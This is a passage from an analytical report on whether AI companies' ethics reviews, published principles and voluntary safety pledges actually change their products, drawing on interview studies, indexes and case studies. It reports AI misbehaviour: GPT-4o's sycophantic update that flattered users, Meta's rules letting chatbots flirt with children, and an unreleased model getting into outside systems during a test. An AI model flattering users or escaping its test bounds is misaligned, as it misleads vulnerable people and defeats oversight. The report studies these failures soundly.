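First, launches took priority. Leaders set release dates, and product managers controlled the time and money available before then. If a dataset needed relabelling and nobody had budgeted for it, the ethics staff had to ask the product team to pay. Teams also tended to ask for advice late, sometimes after training the model, when a major change was least practical.

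The second barrier was measurement. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had few numbers of their own to offer. An intern the researchers call James had to look for proof that harm from the platform would cost his company more than limiting engagement would. He never saw anyone find strong enough proof. When staff gave engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

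The third was constant reorganisation. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Staff without formal power depend on knowing the right people, so a reorganisation can undo months of work.

Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. One of them, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A responsible AI team can evidently exist for years without working on some of the products that need it most.

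Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or just freer to talk.

### Established procedures, little authority

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). They asked separately whether these staff had established procedures and whether the procedures changed products, and the answers about establishing procedures were much more encouraging.

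Staff often began by building a measurement for one product. If it worked, they turned it into a reusable tool and then added it to software that engineers across the company already used. One team added a fairness measure to its company's system for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Engineers then saw the measure next to the business results without having to ask for it. But a participant warned that "having people take action on it" was another matter.

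Participants had far more control over finding problems than fixing them. This makes sense, because measuring a problem barely affects the product team's work, while fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One scientist, whose team joined a major project three months before launch, summed up the team's instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so the existence of a formal review is weak evidence that it has power.

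Some participants didn't want to make the final decision. They thought product managers should make it, since they also had to consider whether the product was useful and affordable. So an overruled recommendation doesn't always mean the process failed. In one case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point. It did accept more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

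### How a reviewer without authority gets a change made

Suppose a reviewer of the invented homework chatbot notices that lonely children are becoming dependent on it. She wants the team to spend three weeks retraining it, but she can't block the launch.

The reviewer first has to hear about the product in time, which often depends on personal contacts, and then get access to it. One of Ahlawat's participants had to write special software to collect a product's answers because the product team hadn't provided a test version that matched the real one. Suppose the reviewer then finds signs of dependence in 30 of 500 long conversations. Nobody has to act on that finding, so she needs an argument that matters to the head of the product, who would lose three weeks by doing so.

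She could take her results to a company lawyer. If the lawyer decides that the law requires a change, the product head can no longer weigh it against other priorities. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this was the most effective tactic, and one participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement. The tactic fails when no law covers the harm or when the lawyers consider a penalty unlikely. It can also produce the wrong change, since a lawyer might be satisfied with a warning that children won't read. Some participants also said their teams had moved to legal compliance at the expense of work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control.

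Staff can make a speculative risk concrete by showing a product head what happened when another company's chatbot harmed a child. The staff whom Wang and colleagues interviewed used other companies' failures in this way. The argument is strongest during a crisis. Ahlawat's participants had unusual freedom to change products during elections, public unrest and scandals, and one temporary measure for sensitive content grew into a broader project. But the product head may reply that the other chatbot was different, and a new kind of harm has no precedent. People also make poor fixes when they panic. One company rushed out a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

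She could use a metric to show that children who depend on the chatbot learn less, or that their parents cancel subscriptions. One of Ali's interviewees very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Making the rate of dependence one of the team's official targets would last longer, as some of Ahlawat's participants tried to do with shared goals. This approach fails when the harm improves the company's numbers. A dependent child may use the chatbot more, which looks like success to a company that measures engagement. It also works badly for harms to small groups, because fixing them barely changes an average.

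She could persuade a vice-president to order the delay. Executives can order changes that no law requires, so this can work even when the harm is legal, unfamiliar and profitable. But it depends on one person, who may leave, lose an internal argument or have a bonus tied to the launch. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it stood in the way of a release. Budget cuts are another danger, and several of Ahlawat's participants lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews.

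If none of these works, she can ask for the fix in a later version. Ethics staff often negotiated such timetables, which are reasonable for minor faults but leave the first users exposed. Her last options are to complain outside the company or resign. One of Ali's interviewees left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if he did.

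Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version that a company can release. Staff can usually do something about harms that are illegal, notorious or bad for business. They are much less likely to succeed with other harms unless a powerful person cares. One product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get such work started if it would seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk.

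### What product managers do

Responsible AI staff may underestimate their influence or blame other people for their own failures, so it is useful to check their accounts against those of product staff. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 American product managers who used generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. About half of the respondents were product managers, and many of the others worked in product marketing or design.

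About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice, but no single practice reached half.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Improving transparency, for example by documenting a model | 30.7% |
| Using methods that explain a model's behaviour | 30.4% |
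| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Red-teaming | 14.2% |
| None of these | 19.8% |

These figures describe daily work with AI more than the safety of AI products. Smith and colleagues included people who only used chatbots or AI assistants in their own jobs. For them, protecting privacy might mean keeping customers' details out of a chatbot, which doesn't make any product safer. The low figure for red-teaming may partly reflect respondents who had no AI product to test. The list doesn't include delaying a launch, which would have been the clearest sign that reviews have power.

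Respondents were more likely to report each of the eight practices if their company had committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a policy on generative AI. The strongest association was between having a policy and red-teaming, with an odds ratio of 14.44. Smith and colleagues describe this as making red-teaming up to fourteen times more likely, but odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so they can grow much faster than the share of people who do it. If 3% of staff at companies without a policy did red-teaming (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 31% did at companies with one, roughly ten times the share. Only about 43 respondents did any red-teaming, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

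The link with principles may have causes other than the principles themselves. Principles were most strongly associated with training (odds ratio 7.06), and Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce the two together. Each respondent also reported both the company's policies and their own behaviour. Someone who cares about responsible AI is more likely to notice a policy and to act well without one.

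The interviews show more clearly how people reconnect principles with daily work, which Smith and colleagues call "recoupling". Individuals could take some steps without permission, such as checking a model's answers, protecting private data or asking how a supplier had trained its model, and these rarely slowed a launch. Audits, bias tests and red-teaming needed specialists, money and management support, and people were more likely to report them where the company offered clear incentives. One interviewee described a system that turned good habits into a requirement by having staff record each dataset's source and terms of use. The approved record became part of the product's file, where compliance staff could check it.

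Staff were still rewarded for shipping products. One interviewee said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster. Ethics staff gave Ali and colleagues a very similar account. The two accounts are more convincing together than either is alone, because the two groups have different reasons to complain.

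Ethics staff described product managers as the people with power over products, but the product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior managers, not as "gatekeepers" who decide what gets through. One product manager trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the tool he was using. People have a motive to place responsibility elsewhere, so the product managers may be understating their power, partly to avoid blame. But if ethics staff wait for product managers to act and product managers assume that someone else has acted, a known problem can get past several sensible people and reach the public.

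Google funded this research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitations, although the researchers promised that it would not see the data. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually interested in responsible AI.

### More formal reviews, and more automatic ones

The interviews by Ali and Ahlawat are now partly out of date. Ahlawat finished hers in July 2023, when many companies were still rushing to release their first generative AI products. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI work that had depended on volunteers became more formal from 2023, with specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and required documentation. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many employees are now officially assigned this work.

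Responsible AI work has become more formal, but the staff who do it have not necessarily gained power. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff were still making this complaint in 2025, describing small teams and unrealistic deadlines. But the count covers papers rather than companies, many of the papers date from before the work became more formal, and most concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so we can learn little from the interviews about whether the formal launch rules at those companies work.

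*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is still used in some cases, such as for new kinds of risk, but it is no longer the default, and the product team usually decides whether to ask for it.

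Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman of Meta told the privacy association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", and described software that applies rules people have written in advance. In October 2025 the company cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. Meta said technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025).

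Automation has advantages over informal influence because a written rule applies to every team, doesn't depend on a reviewer's friendships and survives a reorganisation. But the reviewer of the homework chatbot looked at conversations and found dependence, a harm missing from the team's list. Under an automated process she might never see the product. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

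No one has publicly measured whether Meta's new reviews miss more harm than the old ones. The nearest evidence concerns content moderation, which deals with users' posts after a product has launched. Meta employees complained to the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and AI systems that misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English (reported in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse at unusual cases. In product reviews, human judgement is probably most valuable in those unusual cases.

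### Harms that leave no trace

None of these researchers measured harm to users. They studied what staff tried to do and whether colleagues listened. This evidence may make reviews look weaker than they are, because people can see when a product fails after a reviewer was overruled, but a harm that a reviewer prevented leaves nothing to report. Ahlawat's participants, for example, knew of generative AI problems that staff had identified before release and that dominated the news afterward.

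Reviewers without authority may still achieve something through informal influence. It may work best early, when a short conversation can change a design before anyone has become attached to it. Ali's interviewees described good experiences of this kind. Such a change might never appear in a list of rejected launches, and the product manager might later remember it as the product team's own idea. Ahlawat and colleagues also point out that staff struggle to show which harms they averted, which makes it harder to keep their funding. A company could therefore cut an effective review team because the team left little evidence of its work.

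But an ineffective team would leave just as little evidence, so the argument can't show that any particular team prevents harm. The cases in the interviews suggest that informal influence sometimes improves a product but often gives way to a deadline. A sample of 25 or 26 volunteers can't show how often each happens.

Companies could learn more about how much power their reviews have without counting harms that never occurred. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often a company approves a product update that crosses the limit on a bias measure. For the homework chatbot, the company could record what the reviewer asked for, what the team changed and whether the launch went ahead over her objection.

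## What companies' public documents promise and prove

Public documents are easier to study than interviews with staff, which are hard to arrange and even harder to check. Anyone can read a company's promise, compare it with last year's version and look for signs that the company kept it.

Four things are easy to confuse here. Take the invented company that promised its products would be "safe for minors".

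| | The homework chatbot | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company announces that its products are safe for minors | Principles, pledges and frameworks |
| Disclosure | It publishes the failure rate from its tests | Reports and product documentation |
| Practice | It delays the launch until the failure rate is low enough | Internal records and staff |
| Effect | Fewer children get harmful answers than if the company had promised nothing | The product's behaviour, compared with what would otherwise have happened |

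Promises, disclosure, practice and effect don't always occur together. A company could publish honest figures about a bad chatbot, or test a good one thoroughly and publish nothing. Studies of documents mostly measure promises and disclosure, but people often cite the results as if they measured practice or effect.

### Who publishes principles, and who explains them

The 24 companies in de Laat's survey made very similar promises but differed much more in what they told the public about carrying them out. Fourteen had reported no concrete steps in governing AI, and seven had published nothing about putting their principles into practice. Half had produced no training materials or software tools. Eight had set up an ethics committee or advisory group, but the five largest of those eight companies had no standing panel of outsiders.

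Early in 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies, reported in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* that 77 of 200 influential technology firms had public AI principles, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. The Alliance repeated the figure of 77 in July, compared with 52 in 2023 (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2026). Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Oracle, Spotify and Uber were among the firms that still had none.

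Pressure from investors may explain some of the growth. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of investors that began asking 44 companies to publish AI principles in September 2022. Within about a year and a half, 19 had done so, and some companies said the coalition had prompted or hastened their decision. The forestalling model leaves out this motive, since shareholders can ask for principles whether or not a law is likely. But the Alliance convened the coalition itself, so it was evaluating its own campaign. ChatGPT also came out two months after the campaign began, and many of the 19 would probably have published something anyway.

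Changes in the scoring rules can look like changes in conduct. In 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance counted 16 companies that had carried out human rights impact assessments of AI, which are studies of how a product could affect rights such as privacy. In the next round it found no company with proof of a comprehensive assessment. It had made its criteria stricter between the rounds, so the drop doesn't mean that companies stopped doing assessments.

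### From "ethics" to "safety"

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word, and 11 of those used such a word just once. The article that used these words most was about the appointment of a compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, compared with seven mentions of ethics.

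The academic papers that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote used the language of ethics more often, in 31 of 180 cases. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. This suggests that word choice depends partly on the audience.

Word counts are easy to misread. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its actions. Mentions of "safe" rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company with a popular product has more to write about safety than a research laboratory. The counts also don't account for how much OpenAI published each year.

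Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, a strange charge against a company that barely used ethical language. Their better argument is that the term "safety" gives technical staff more influence and pushes aside questions about justice or jobs. This is plausible, but a study of texts can't show who had influence inside OpenAI. They recommend further research on whether the company's statements match its technical practice.

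The change of vocabulary from "ethics" to "safety" could improve product safety. Many early principles promised security and robustness without promising that a product would be safe for the people using it, and "safety" can be easier to test than "ethics". But the harms a company's rules cover matter more than the vocabulary, and they can change without any change in how often the company uses the word "safety". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale outside its safety framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A model's persuasiveness would therefore no longer trigger the framework's launch rules.

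### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 principles included a list of applications it would not pursue. De Laat summarizes the list as covering AI that causes overall harm or injures people, illegitimate surveillance, and uses that violate international law or human rights. In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in the announcement that there was a global competition for AI leadership and they believed democracies should lead.

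Google's new principles still mention international law and human rights. But an employee who objects to a contract can no longer cite a specific ban and has to argue from general values instead. Nobody outside Google knows how many contracts the company refused because of the ban, so it's unclear how much its practice changed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

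### Weaker promises to pause

The same four companies also weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its first policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (as quoted by PC Gamer) if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that requirement.

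Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to provide some of the safeguards that its future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

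Not all of these reasons support dropping the pledge. A company can act while uncertain about a threshold, and Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The argument about impossible safeguards is even weaker, because a pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate is meant for that situation.

The case for the change depends mostly on competitors. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The argument is serious because if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how others build AI. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. At that time it hoped governments would step in by the time the pledge became expensive, and by 2026 that hope had faded. In the forestalling model, companies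 also restrain themselves less when a law becomes less likely, although Anthropic says it needed governments to make everyone act together.

Anthropic also claims that the old policy changed its products. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it developed classifiers that filter both users' requests and the model's answers. It put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is unusually direct evidence that a voluntary promise affected a product, but it comes from the company itself. Anthropic also describes the cost as reasonable, so the promise seems to have worked while it was affordable, and the company rewrote it before it became very expensive.

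A smaller example shows that a company can loosen a promise without acting in bad faith. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but a company can't normally double a legal deadline after missing it.

OpenAI's change was more limited. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions, and outsiders could easily check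 only the announcement.

The index's reviewers think that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Semafor reports that the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. That would mean the original pledges were never very credible, but if the leaders are wrong, the companies gave up a useful restraint too early.

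Companies have still paused training after weakening their pledges. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI suspended its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. Anthropic delayed the training of a new model in November 2026. A company with a weaker pledge may still pause, but outsiders have less to hold it to if it doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

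### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether companies had kept their 2023 promises. (This is a different Wang from the one who interviewed responsible AI staff.) They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A general promise about research on social risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

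They then looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 signatories, making 480 judgments. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if they found enough evidence and zero if they didn't.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

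Apple's score needs context because the company signed in July 2024, a year after the first signatories, and had only about five months before evidence collection ended. The weight-security scores need even more context, because some signatories built few models of their own and so had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with very different businesses.

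The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership probably raised their scores directly, because some of the indicators cover whether a company takes part in a forum for sharing information. The members are also large developers with plenty of staff to write documents. Their high scores therefore don't show that membership makes companies keep their promises.

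### When silence is evidence

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have acted. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their word. They may also have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. One of the interviewed employees explained that some companies keep quiet about responsible AI work because they fear criticism.

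Assessments of a company can depend heavily on where researchers look, as they did with Amazon. In September 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance recorded that Amazon had published principles, but had no ethics committee and no description of how it put the principles into practice. Three years earlier, however, de Laat found that Amazon had built tools for explaining a model's predictions into one of its main AI services. Amazon also scored at least 60% in the White House study, which used evidence from only three months after the Alliance's table.

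A company's silence about a safety task is still some evidence that it doesn't do the task, because companies like to advertise good work. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies that do the work would publish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies do some safety task properly and the rest publish nothing about it.

| Share of companies doing the task that publish evidence | Chance that a silent company does the task |
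|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 44% |

If nearly every company that does a task publishes evidence of it, the absence of published evidence is strong evidence that a company isn't doing it. If hardly any do, a company that publishes nothing is only slightly less likely than average to be doing the task. Watermarking images is probably closer to the first case, because a company gains little by hiding it, and protection against insider theft is closer to the second.

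Public reporting is different because the company has promised the disclosure itself. A signatory that releases a model covered by the commitment without publishing a report has broken its word, whatever it did in private. But the wording leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company behind its rivals could therefore have released several new models without having to publish a report.

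In May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul pledge, which committed them to publishing a safety framework. Two years later, neither had published one, according to the Future of Life Institute, though both may have good internal procedures.

### The 2026 index

The White House study ends in 2024, before most of today's products existed. The Future of Life Institute collected more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. It assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F, which the institute averaged.

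No company did better than C+. The table leaves out three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
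| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that launch reviewers can stop a product. The index assesses this under safety frameworks, where its reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind for not making clear who decides.

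Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy on paper but was also enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

"Current harms" is the area closest to product safety. It combines the results of standard safety tests with safeguards, reported incidents and military work. Companies with better frameworks generally did better here, but Meta, which has a published framework, got D-, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, got C-. The institute's report suggests that Chinese regulation, more than the companies' own initiative, accounts for much of Z.ai and Alibaba's rating on frameworks, and regulation may have affected their products too. One reviewer cautioned that this area doesn't fully represent current harm. Emotional dependence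 on a chatbot, for instance, is hard to measure and compare.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. A less worried panel might have given the same companies Bs. A company could also make a very safe chatbot and fail two of the indicators, because they reward cooperation with the institute's aims. One is for answering its survey, and the other is for endorsing a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

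Small differences in score mean little because the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is not much of a decline, since its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection has some merit for filters, which a hospital and a games company might reasonably set differently, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

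### Testing the products themselves

A behavioural test avoids some of these problems because a well-written policy can't raise a model's score. The index draws on several such tests, including Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which covers robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI did best on such tests, while Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies. These results broadly match the companies' grades for safety frameworks, except that Alibaba, which has no framework, did better than expected.

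Testing each product can also reveal differences that a company-wide promise doesn't show. Suppose the invented company also sells a cheaper homework chatbot, and an outside tester finds harmful answers in 0.35% of the first chatbot's conversations and 3% of the cheaper one's. The promise that products are "safe for minors" covers both, so it wouldn't help a parent choose between them.

A good test result doesn't rule out serious harm. OpenAI was among the best on these benchmarks, but it faces a lawsuit over a user's death, and the family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. Each benchmark covers only certain kinds of behaviour, and a model may behave differently in a test than with real customers.

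### Why a score can't show that a promise worked

Suppose a company promises to test its models, and a later study finds that it does. The promise may have caused the testing, but the company may also have made the promise because it was already testing. Or it may have tested because it feared lawsuits or because customers demanded it. For example, a company might check that its AI agents finish their tasks mainly because few customers would pay for an agent that only appears to.

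The design of the White House study makes this problem worse. The companies first signed in July 2023, but part of the search for evidence covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". A company could therefore earn a point for something it did before it promised anything.

A better design would score companies before and after the promise, and compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose the signatories' average rose from 40% to 60%, while the others' rose from 35% to 50%. The others improved by 15 points without signing, so the promise seems to account for only about five of the signatories' 20 points. This estimate could be too high, because the companies that chose to sign may have been planning to improve anyway. It could also be too low, if the signatories' promises put pressure on other companies to improve. Anthropic claims its policy had this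 kind of influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. Six months after making a commitment, each company would publish a report on what it had done, including whether the promise had changed its actions. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, but a dated claim about a specific decision on a particular product is much easier to check against internal records and staff memories than a general claim to be responsible.

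## Four release decisions in detail

A single release decision can reveal more than a score about whether a company's promise affects its product, because outsiders can ask what reviewers found and what the company did next. Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 are unusually well documented. OpenAI released an update despite its testers' unease, and 17 months later it shelved a model after testing it. Meta approved internal rules that let its chatbots flirt with children. Anthropic postponed training a planned model.

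### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had no launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release.

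The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. These users were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", thought the update felt slightly off.

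The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concerns in the channel were never recorded in the formal test results. Each side also has a reason to favor its own version, since the company looks less careless if the warning was vague and the testers look wiser if it was precise.

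In its account, OpenAI says "we" made the launch decision and doesn't name the person responsible. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for his team. The company gave more weight to the favourable user data than to the testers' judgement, and later called this "the wrong call".

User trials are a poor way to find this kind of harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical trial of 20,000 people, that would be 14 people, too few to noticeably change an average. If flattery made those 14 use ChatGPT for longer, their extra use would have counted in the update's favour.

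OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version within a few days.

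The withdrawal didn't end the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was among the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it would be wrong to blame it for these cases, which are better evidence of the company's wider failure to look for this harm. Its investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, but not yet for signs of distress.

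Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

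The commercial pressure remained. In October Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Meta's chatbot standards, August 2025

At OpenAI, a sensible principle had no matching launch test. Meta had detailed written rules, and some of the rules were themselves harmful.

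Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. The document said the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, but they still set the limit of what was acceptable.

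Meta's official position was much stricter. According to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*, a company representative told Reuters that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". A contractor following the document could therefore have approved an answer that the company's policies banned.

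The document listed approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, so the reviewers must have known about it. They may not all have read and considered every example. In a document of that length, a lawyer and the ethicist might each have assumed that the other had checked the passages on children. But that is a guess, and it is also possible that people read the passages and thought them acceptable.

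Nobody has shown how often Meta's chatbots behaved in the ways the rules allowed, or how many children were affected. The document is evidence of what the company was prepared to accept. The consequences could have been large. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey cited a survey which found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companion chatbots, though not necessarily Meta's.

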